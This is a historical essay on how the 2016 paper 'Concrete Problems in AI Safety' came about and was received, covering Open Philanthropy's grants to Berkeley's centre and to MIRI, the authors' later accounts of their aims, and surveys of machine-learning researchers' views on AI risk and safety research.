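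The grants were also small. Many projects received an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. An established researcher can add a topic with a grant of this size, but can hardly create a research group. Dewey, who had helped to run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He considered nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them, but had little confidence in these judgements because he had not evaluated the projects in depth.

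The letter probably had some influence on public funding too. Open Philanthropy understood that a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, had contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for wording similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy was not sure that the grants had played any part in this, but it concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government funders than it had thought. *Concrete Problems* had no author with that advantage in 2016.

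### Open Philanthropy's favourites in 2016

In the week that *Concrete Problems* came out, Open Philanthropy announced that it was "very excited" about the paper. It recommended the paper as a guide to how tractable the risks were and as an example of "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund". It also disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers. The announcement gave researchers seeking safety grants a list of problems that the field's most active new funder liked.

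The endorsement came after the paper, however, and Open Philanthropy does not appear among the paper's funders. Four of the authors were employed by a laboratory, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Philanthropic money explains little about how *Concrete Problems* came to exist, though it may explain some of the research that followed.

Open Philanthropy's biggest commitment that summer was a $5,555,550 grant for Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) wanted a centre because it would help researchers learn about safety and perhaps build a career on it, give those already interested more time for the work, and, if well funded and at a major university, help establish the subject as part of AI research. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. His collaborators included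 Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley and professors at Cornell and Michigan.

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this was committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not start a centre without substantial new money. New funding turned one professor's research programme into an institution, whereas *Concrete Problems* had the backing of laboratories from the beginning.

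Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its relevant technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

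### Four co-authors review a rival agenda

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work difficult to assess, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and set up a review. All five belonged to the agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a formal system can reason about itself.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers for its review of MIRI's research were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, all of whom co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student outside the organization. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss their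 impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might support. It compared the reviewed output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year.

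The reviews are more varied than this verdict. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimates that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like MIRI's paper on self-reference. One of the advisers found that paper the most impressive of the MIRI work they knew, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

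The reviewers liked "Inductive Coherence" less. It describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but one professor pointed out that the running time of its algorithm grows double-exponentially. A calculation that takes 2^(2^n) steps takes about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Another adviser suggested studying a real system instead, such as DeepMind's Go program, and gave as an example of good research double Q-learning, which corrects a popular reinforcement learning method's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Someone with this taste would naturally prefer the experiments in *Concrete Problems* to MIRI's theorems.

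The advisers may have been judging a competitor, and the reviews by outside professors are only a partial safeguard, because Open Philanthropy asked the professors different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which Beckstead explains the plan. The professors were to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning. Only the advisers were to assess how much such results would help with the risks from AI. The professors' opinions therefore support the conclusion that MIRI had made limited progress, but the conclusion that its agenda was less promising than others rests mainly on the judgment of the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff.

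Several facts make shared taste a more likely explanation than bias. Amodei and Steinhardt had discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky as early as October 2013, so their opinions of MIRI probably did not come from writing the 2016 paper. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for recent papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest in MIRI's favour. Very few people both understood machine learning and cared about long-term risks, so a funder looking for such people in 2016 would have found it hard to avoid those who wrote *Concrete Problems*.

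Four people helped write one agenda and then advised on the funding of another. Their influence on that funding did not depend on whether other researchers found their paper persuasive, so funding is an imperfect measure of an agenda's support among researchers.

### Manners and location

Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI extended beyond its technical research. It believed that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment. It also thought some had become reluctant to work on the risks at all for fear of being associated with MIRI. If Open Philanthropy was right, *Concrete Problems* had an advantage beyond its technical content, because researchers could cite it without embarrassment. But Open Philanthropy offered no systematic evidence for this impression.

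Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from Taylor, very little practical experience of machine learning. It had an intuition that safety research would work best in close contact with the most advanced AI research, for instance at the top laboratories, but said the laboratories had yet to show what safety work they would produce. It did not review MIRI's machine-learning agenda thoroughly, because very little work on it existed yet.

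Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. The grant advisers who had co-written *Concrete Problems* thus acknowledged a debt to MIRI's earlier work, even though they doubted its current research.

### MIRI's reply

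MIRI welcomed the money, its largest grant to that point, and described the reviews as "generally negative". It thought most of the criticisms were either reasonable or would take a longer conversation to resolve. It objected mainly to the reviewers' view that two papers were unimportant, since those papers had led directly to logical induction. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers could not foresee this, either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

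Soares had written down his predictions before the reviews came in. For "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would think it middling, and 20% each for good and bad. He expected the advisers to be harsher about its importance for AI risk, with a 45% chance of "bad". MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the negative reviews were weak evidence against its research, but outsiders also had no quick way of recognising success. Open Philanthropy noted the warning and said it saw no compelling alternative.

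Soares replied that MIRI did not intend the double-exponential algorithm as a practical method. He considered it progress because it would eventually finish, while the best earlier theories of ideal reasoning described calculations that no computer could ever finish. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was valuable, but expected the existing machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. He also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought the real disagreement was partly the one he had with Christiano, about the need for a sound theory, and partly about whether basic research could change which kind of system people built first.

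Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares attached, said that progress in safety mainly meant making problems clear enough for people to see that they were open. He expected simple ideas, rather than impressive mathematics, to win over future graduate students. *Concrete Problems* fits that description fairly well, although it covers different problems.

### The larger grant of 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy explained the change mainly by a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments,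 but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

The second reason was that in 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the area, and a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement of MIRI than it intended. It worried less about this after making several more grants to other groups. The size of the 2016 grant was therefore partly a signal to others, not just a measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued the research.

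The new grant was worth $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous one and slightly more than the $1.1 million a year that Russell's centre was receiving. The extra money did not attract more machine-learning researchers to agent foundations. MIRI used its funds mostly to pay its own staff, who were by then starting to keep their results private, and the grant gave researchers at Google or OpenAI no new reason to work on the agenda's problems.

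## What the authors said they were trying to do

Most of the testimony about the aims of *Concrete Problems* comes from two of its six authors, Amodei and Olah. In 2016 they presented the paper as a practical step towards reliable machine learning. Amodei later said that he also meant the research to lead towards far more powerful systems, and Olah remembered the paper as partly a campaign to make AI safety respectable.

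### The announcements of June 2016

Christiano and Greg Brockman announced the paper on 21 June in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They wrote that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, a doubt Andrew Ng shared. They answered that some of the problems were already appearing in OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. They hoped the paper would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere, and invited readers to suggest joint papers.

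Olah wrote on Google's research blog the next day that he expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. He called the five problems minor at present but said they would matter for future systems. He also said machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of them. Both announcements praise collaboration between institutions, and neither mentions superintelligence or human-level AI.

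### Amodei on short-term and long-term risk

That summer Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI. Speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. Conn discussed this with Amodei and Seth Baum, then director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in an interview published on 31 August as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016).

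Amodei said his interest in safety came from building neural networks at Baidu and Google and seeing how badly they could fail on unfamiliar input, such as speech in an accent missing from the training data. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because its training data contained mostly white people. Amodei thought the software should have detected that the pictures were unlike its training data. He worried more about reinforcement learning, because it lets neural networks control physical equipment.

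He found a fair amount of earlier research, but it was scattered, often tied to one application, and mostly older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted researchers to stick, for now, to the kinds of system people were actually building. He meant the paper to fill the gap between that earlier research and their work. He called his disagreement with people who studied extreme scenarios "more tactical". He preferred to test for a suspected problem, learn which part of it was real, and test again.

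Amodei argued for this approach more fully in a July 2017 conversation with the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who summarised it in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Amodei thought that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine learning research. He gave the example of specifying goals. Researchers had mostly worked on making systems predict and act, because goals such as winning at Go are simple to state. If those abilities got far ahead of methods for specifying complicated goals, the first very capable systems might arrive before anyone had enough practice at telling them what to do.

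Kaufman asked why such work needed altruists if companies wanted it anyway. Amodei replied that it is more useful in the long run than in the short run, so companies tend to invest too little in it. He added that machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on what interested them. If he was right, a paper could redirect research by making a topic interesting, without first persuading researchers that AI could end the world.

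### What the announcements left out

Later that month Amodei was franker in a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said he had not been happy with how the safety community phrased things. In his view, it discussed AGI abstractly, in terms of utility functions and incentives, with hidden assumptions and little that anyone could act on. He also thought machine-learning researchers were "a little bit confused", because many believed that AI safety was about machines malevolently attacking their creators, or worried that talking about safety would encourage that fear.

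His solution was to do research that would ultimately point towards AGI without constantly mentioning it. Since nobody could experiment on AGI, he looked for present-day problems with the same structure. The photo software is a small case of distributional shift, and an AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world would be a large one.

Amodei's reasons for leaving superintelligence out were partly about presentation. He told Wiblin that AGI would definitely arrive eventually and that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the default outcome, and thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that safety would become clear as AGI approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

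"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly predicted that its experiments would help with long-term risks, and Amodei was discussing Bostrom in public ten weeks after it appeared. Both facts count against the charge, which a sceptic could make, that the paper disguised Bostrom's concerns. Amodei also accepted that the research might turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on AGI, and said he would be happy with that.

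### Early reactions

In August 2016 Amodei said the response had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected, and that the press had understood the paper as the work of serious engineers, not alarmists. Coverage in the trade publication eWeek gives this some support, since it adopted the authors' framing. Its article *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* repeated Olah's line about real machine-learning research and quoted from OpenAI's announcement.

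Among AI researchers, Amodei's main example was Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term warnings, who had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". His approval shows that someone could reject talk of superintelligence and still welcome the paper. Etzioni had already called for safety research in the 1994 paper on Asimov's rule, so his approval doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

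People already worried about long-term risk were pleased too. Krakovna's *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, called the paper a milestone. Two years later Krakovna worked on part of the agenda herself, publishing the conveyor-belt experiments on side effects, though she hadn't needed persuading that safety mattered. In August, MIRI listed the paper among several signs that alignment was going "(relatively) mainstream", alongside Russell's research and DeepMind's work on interrupting agents.

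In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the response within OpenAI was more mixed. Most people there thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He had tried to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and a new paper on training systems from people's preferences. He said some colleagues now saw what safety research could look like, while others saw only machine learning and no connection to AGI. OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start.

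The two accounts are compatible. People could praise the list of problems without working on them, whereas Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI had to decide whether to spend their time on them. OpenAI employed several of the authors and was unusually sympathetic to their aims, but even there, after a year of concrete examples, the relevance of the work was still unsettled. The paper's framing had made the research look feasible, but to some readers it had also made the research look like something other than safety.

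### "Almost a kind of political project"

In early 2021 Amodei, Olah and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, an AI company. A year later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), both Amodeis mentioned *Concrete Problems* as part of the founders' shared history. Dario Amodei still favoured experiments over theory, but he thought models with some of the properties that would make future systems dangerous had existed only for the previous couple of years, and perhaps not five years earlier. On that view, researchers in 2016 could use experiments to illustrate the long-term dangers but could not observe them directly.

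Anthropic's co-founders discussed the origins of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a video conversation. They mention a White House visit in 2023, so they were speaking at least seven years after the paper. One of them recalled it as seemingly the first mainstream paper on AI safety and asked how it came about. Amodei joked that he had started it to put off another project, which he had since forgotten. He said that he and Olah decided to write down some open problems because people usually discussed safety very abstractly, and he wanted to "ground it in the ML" of the time. He remembered this as almost a strange idea.

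Olah then described the paper differently, calling it "almost a kind of political project" at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. (Transcripts of the video do not label speakers reliably, but Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story".) The goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and then to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing.

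Olah did not think the list of problems had "held up that well", and said they were not really the right ones. He valued the paper for building consensus that AI safety concerns were real and deserved serious attention.

In 2016 Amodei had explained the paper's mixture of old and new problems as a literature review that the field needed. For Olah, familiar problems also had the advantage that colleagues already accepted them. Amodei had described the authors as people who found that they shared a perspective, whereas Olah described choosing them partly for their credibility and their different employers. Both accounts could be true, since people who share a perspective can also be useful allies. But if Olah is right, the paper's breadth and its authors' affiliations, which helped its list of problems spread, were part of a plan.

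### How far to trust the later account

Olah was describing events from at least seven years earlier, but documents from the time support much of what he said. The paper thanks the Google Brain team for encouraging its authors to publish, and both announcements stress cooperation between institutions. While Amodei was still at Baidu, Open Philanthropy interviewed him, Olah and Steinhardt about systemic issues in machine learning and about research that industry neglected, so all three were thinking about what the field overlooked before they co-wrote the paper. The figure of 20 researchers comes only from Olah's memory, and he did not say how many of them needed convincing.

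The founders also have an interest in the story. Anthropic presents itself as a company that studies safety by experiment, and it benefits from a history in which this approach began with its founders' own paper. Some of the press coverage also came from a future co-founder, who wrote about the paper as a journalist before leaving for the AI industry later in 2016. Olah's criticism of the problem list is more believable because it does nothing for the company's reputation. His view that the paper was "a pretty important moment" needs support from people who had no part in it.

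Some of the founders' other memories suggest that the paper had less influence. A co-founder who had come from physics thought that earlier collapses in AI funding and enthusiasm had left researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. In the co-founder's view, this fear made safety hard to discuss, because people have to believe AI could be very powerful before they worry about it. Amodei agreed and thought the field did not escape that mentality until about 2022. If they were right, *Concrete Problems* presented safety in a way that researchers could discuss despite their fear of ambitious ideas, but did not remove that fear.

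Another co-founder, probably the engineer Tom Brown, recalled that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but was not especially good at mathematics. Some people told him he would need to be excellent at decision theory, one of the topics in MIRI's older agenda. Others doubted that powerful AI was coming. He joined OpenAI after people there told him he could contribute through engineering. He did not credit the paper with this decision, but his story shows that some people who wanted to work on AI safety had thought they could not contribute to the more mathematical kind of research.

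### Whom the other agendas hoped to persuade

MIRI also wanted to attract machine-learning researchers, so this aim was not unique to *Concrete Problems*. When MIRI announced its machine-learning programme in May 2016, it expected the work to be easier to collaborate on than its research on logic and game theory, and it thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions. In August, MIRI listed the chance to encourage more alignment work in machine learning among several reasons for the programme.

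The groups differed in what they would give up to attract researchers. MIRI ranked ties with the wider research community third, after technical progress and hiring. It said it focused on the parts of the problem that fit least with academic and industry incentives, which it thought almost everyone else would neglect. Olah wanted problems that his colleagues would already call reasonable. A researcher at Google could work on one of these without having to explain the choice to a manager or a conference reviewer.

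Russell seems to have wanted to change how the whole field saw its job. According to Baum, speaking to Conn, Russell liked to point out that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges. In 2016, Amodei was less ambitious. He did not mind if a large fraction of researchers left safety to others, as long as enough people worked on it, and he thought too few had been doing so a year earlier.

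Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought these problems should not be studied. Baum suggested that people who ignored the problems might be a bigger obstacle, and recalled raising social issues with fellow engineers, who listened and then told him to get back to work. Amodei had heard researchers say that safety was someone else's responsibility. People who ignore such work rarely record why a paper didn't interest them, and few would tell its lead author in person. Most accounts of how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was received come from people who wrote it, welcomed it or later worked with its authors.

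## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Several groups have surveyed the researchers Amodei and Olah hoped to persuade. They mostly contacted people who had published at NeurIPS (known as NIPS until 2018) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. None of them asked about *Concrete Problems*, but their results show what its intended readers thought of the alignment problem, safety research and some ways of presenting both.

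### Opinion just before "Concrete Problems"

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report a survey of researchers with papers at the two conferences in 2015. They wrote to 1,634, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey was open from 3 May to 28 June 2016. *Concrete Problems* came out in the last week of the survey, so nearly all the answers predate it.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave some respondents an excerpt from the 2014 essay in which Russell warns that a machine with an incomplete objective gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It then asked them whether the argument "points at an important problem" and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on this problem today and how hard it was.

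Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems, and 8% thought it more valuable. Respondents were more evenly split on its difficulty, with 33% calling it harder than other problems and 26% easier.

Many researchers therefore accepted Russell's point but did not want to act on it yet, a position close to Andrew Ng's. Another essay on why objectives matter would have repeated what most of them already believed. *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments they could run, which answered their doubts better if they had held back because they saw nothing useful to do. But nobody asked for their reasons, and some may have thought that speech recognition or medical imaging mattered more.

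The excerpt was also an unusually gentle version of the argument. The blog Slate Star Codex described it as basically Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case, presented in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". The passage begins by dismissing worries about "spooky emergent consciousness". Respondents might have been less receptive to Bostrom's paperclip example, but Grace and colleagues did not test another version.

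In answer to another question, 74 respondents described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress, and 11 said that people imagine AI controlling or fighting humanity. Seven blamed fiction. Amodei gave a similar explanation for his colleagues' wariness.

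The sample may not represent the people who decide what laboratories work on. Respondents had fewer citations than a random sample of non-respondents and had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but 82% of respondents worked in universities and only 21% in industry (some did both). The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey.

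### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, has since repeated the questions about Russell's argument in two surveys. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 replies (17%). For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it added four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%). About 1,300 of the 2023 respondents answered each question about Russell's argument.

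| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is unimportant or not real | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Working on it today is more valuable than working on other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Working on it today is less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| It is harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 47–49% | 69% | 70% |

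(Publications give slightly different 2016 figures for the last row.)

Researchers' views changed most on the value of working on the problem now. In 2016, those who thought it less valuable than other work outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023 the two groups were about equal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that even then, respondents did not generally consider it more valuable than other problems.

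The release of ChatGPT cannot explain most of this change, because the 2022 survey closed in August, about four months earlier. Researchers also had not come to expect human-level AI much sooner. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. The typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in all three surveys.

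The problem may have come to look more workable, which was a goal of *Concrete Problems*. Researchers also thought it was harder than before, but a hard problem can still offer plenty to do. The surveys cannot separate the influence of one paper from other changes over those six years, including the spread of large language models and the growth of safety teams. Many people who published in 2021 were also new to the field, so the average could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts invited the 2016 respondents to answer again, and their answers could help settle that point, but its main 2022 results do not report them separately.

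Many researchers were still suspicious of the public debate about AI risk in 2023. That year, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same typical estimate of extinction risk as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce that estimate, though it does not directly test the answers about Russell's argument. Authors with over 1,000 citations were about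 69% as likely to take part as authors in general. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace described its results as "coming soon".

### What researchers meant by safety

The last row of the table covers a question about safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined in 2016 as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, as opposed to improving its capabilities. Their examples were work on making systems easier to interpret, long-term existential risk, formal verification and policy. A respondent who wanted more of any one of these could answer "more", so the result shows support for a broad field, like the one the priorities article covers.

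Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in September and October 2019. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, including some of the 2016 respondents, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Zhang and colleagues had revised the 2016 definition of safety after consulting safety researchers, and described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at acting "in accordance with the operator's intentions". Sixty-eight per cent of respondents wanted safety to have higher priority.

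The new description is closer to *Concrete Problems*. Robustness covers much of distributional shift, and a system that does not do what its operator intended fits the paper's notion of an accident. Zhang and colleagues warned that the new definition might explain some of the increase since 2016. It probably does not explain most of it, because AI Impacts used the old definition again in 2022 and found 69% in favour. In 2023 AI Impacts also gave a random subset of respondents a version of the definition that added work on bias and fairness, and this made no significant difference.

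Support for safety research rose under both definitions, so it did not depend on the engineering one. But it is easy to say that society should do more. Only 15% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents chose "very familiar", the option for people who had worked on safety, while 3% had never heard of it.

The same survey gives weak evidence about the vocabulary researchers preferred. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years. Their top five included preventing critical failures of AI systems and the safety of autonomous vehicles, but not "value alignment". Researchers also rated value alignment significantly lower than the American public did, and critical failures slightly higher. This fits the view that they preferred to think of safety as a matter of engineering failures. But most ratings were close together, at around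 2.5 out of 3, and the two items describe different problems in addition to using different words.

### Which introductions they liked

In a 2022 pilot study of framing, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave eight introductory readings on AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table converts the published orderings into ranks, with an equals sign for readings that Gates and Burns treated as roughly tied.

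| Reading | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
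| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | 6= | not given | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers, over philosophical material. In their comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fear and a focus on existential risk. Several wanted the texts to be "realistic" instead of "speculative", the same contrast Amodei and colleagues had drawn between their own approach and earlier discussion.

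Gates and Burns also called for short technical primers, published papers and "more collections of problems that ML researchers can begin to address immediately", a description that fits *Concrete Problems*. They noted that the texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, many of whom worry about long-term AI risk. The people most concerned about the subject were therefore poor judges of what would appeal to machine-learning researchers.

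The rankings support this conclusion less clearly than the comments do. Steinhardt's text came first, Schulman's in the middle and Christiano's near the bottom, though all three co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Russell's essay has no experiments and discusses superintelligence directly, but did about as well as Schulman's. Readers may have trusted Russell as a senior figure in AI, or liked the essay because it was short.

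Twenty-eight people are also too few to distinguish most of the texts by their ratings. If the difference between one person's ratings of two texts has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across participants, the margin of error on the average difference is about 2.05 × 1.5/√28, or 0.6 points in either direction. An average preference of half a point could therefore easily be due to chance. Eight texts also make 28 pairs, or 84 comparisons across the three ratings, and a few of those would look significant even if the texts were equally good.

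The texts also differ in too many ways at once, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Steinhardt's and Carlsmith's texts have different authors, but Steinhardt's is also a series of blog posts while Carlsmith's is a talk, and they make very different claims. A commenter on Gates's post pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, and that an article on some other subject could have won. The ratings measure how agreeable a text is, not whether it persuades anyone to take the risk seriously. Every participant also read all eight texts in a set order, so earlier texts could have influenced opinions of later ones, and one of the texts was Gates's own talk.

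### Which terms they knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether AI safety vocabulary had spread. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also attended. Participants rated their knowledge of four safety terms on a five-point scale.

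| Term | Origin | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Shared by MIRI and Russell | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems* | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Bostrom, building on Steve Omohundro; part of MIRI's machine-learning agenda as "instrumental incentives" | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | 8% | 77% |

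(Field's abstract describes the 21% as people who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that they knew it at least fairly well.)

"Scalable oversight", a term from *Concrete Problems*, was ahead of "instrumental convergence", a term associated with Bostrom and MIRI, by only two percentage points, or about two people. If *Concrete Problems* had influenced the field's vocabulary more than Bostrom and MIRI did, the gap should have been much larger. "Alignment", the word that MIRI and Russell preferred, was far better known than either term. Yudkowsky's term was the least known, but it predates all of the 2014–16 agendas and describes a specific proposal for what an AI should aim at.

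The test is unfavorable to *Concrete Problems* because it includes only one of the paper's five headings. "Reward hacking" or "distributional shift" might have done much better, although researchers were already using the second term before 2016. The meaning of "scalable oversight" has also changed since 2016, when it concerned the cost of checking a system's work. Field defines it as keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people, which *Concrete Problems* deliberately left aside. Someone who learned the term recently may never have come across the 2016 paper. For comparison, 41% of the same experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

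Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Another possible explanation is that worried people read more about safety. The group familiar with scalable oversight also contained only about 26 people, some of them professional safety researchers.

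Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell's essay again, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the texts significantly changed their views. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on a five-point scale, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

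Ng's objection was still common. Of the participants, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. As in 2016, some researchers thought the danger deserved attention but did not consider it urgent.

### A direct test of the 2016 documents

The studies by Gates and Field suggest that machine-learning researchers prefer to hear about safety from people in their own field, and the comments in Gates's pilot suggest they prefer evidence to speculation. Both preferences would have favoured *Concrete Problems* over MIRI's agendas. But the studies measured them at least six years later, and the only text from 2014–16 that anyone tested was Russell's essay. Nobody has shown comparable researchers *Concrete Problems*, the priorities article and MIRI's agendas and recorded what they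 did next.

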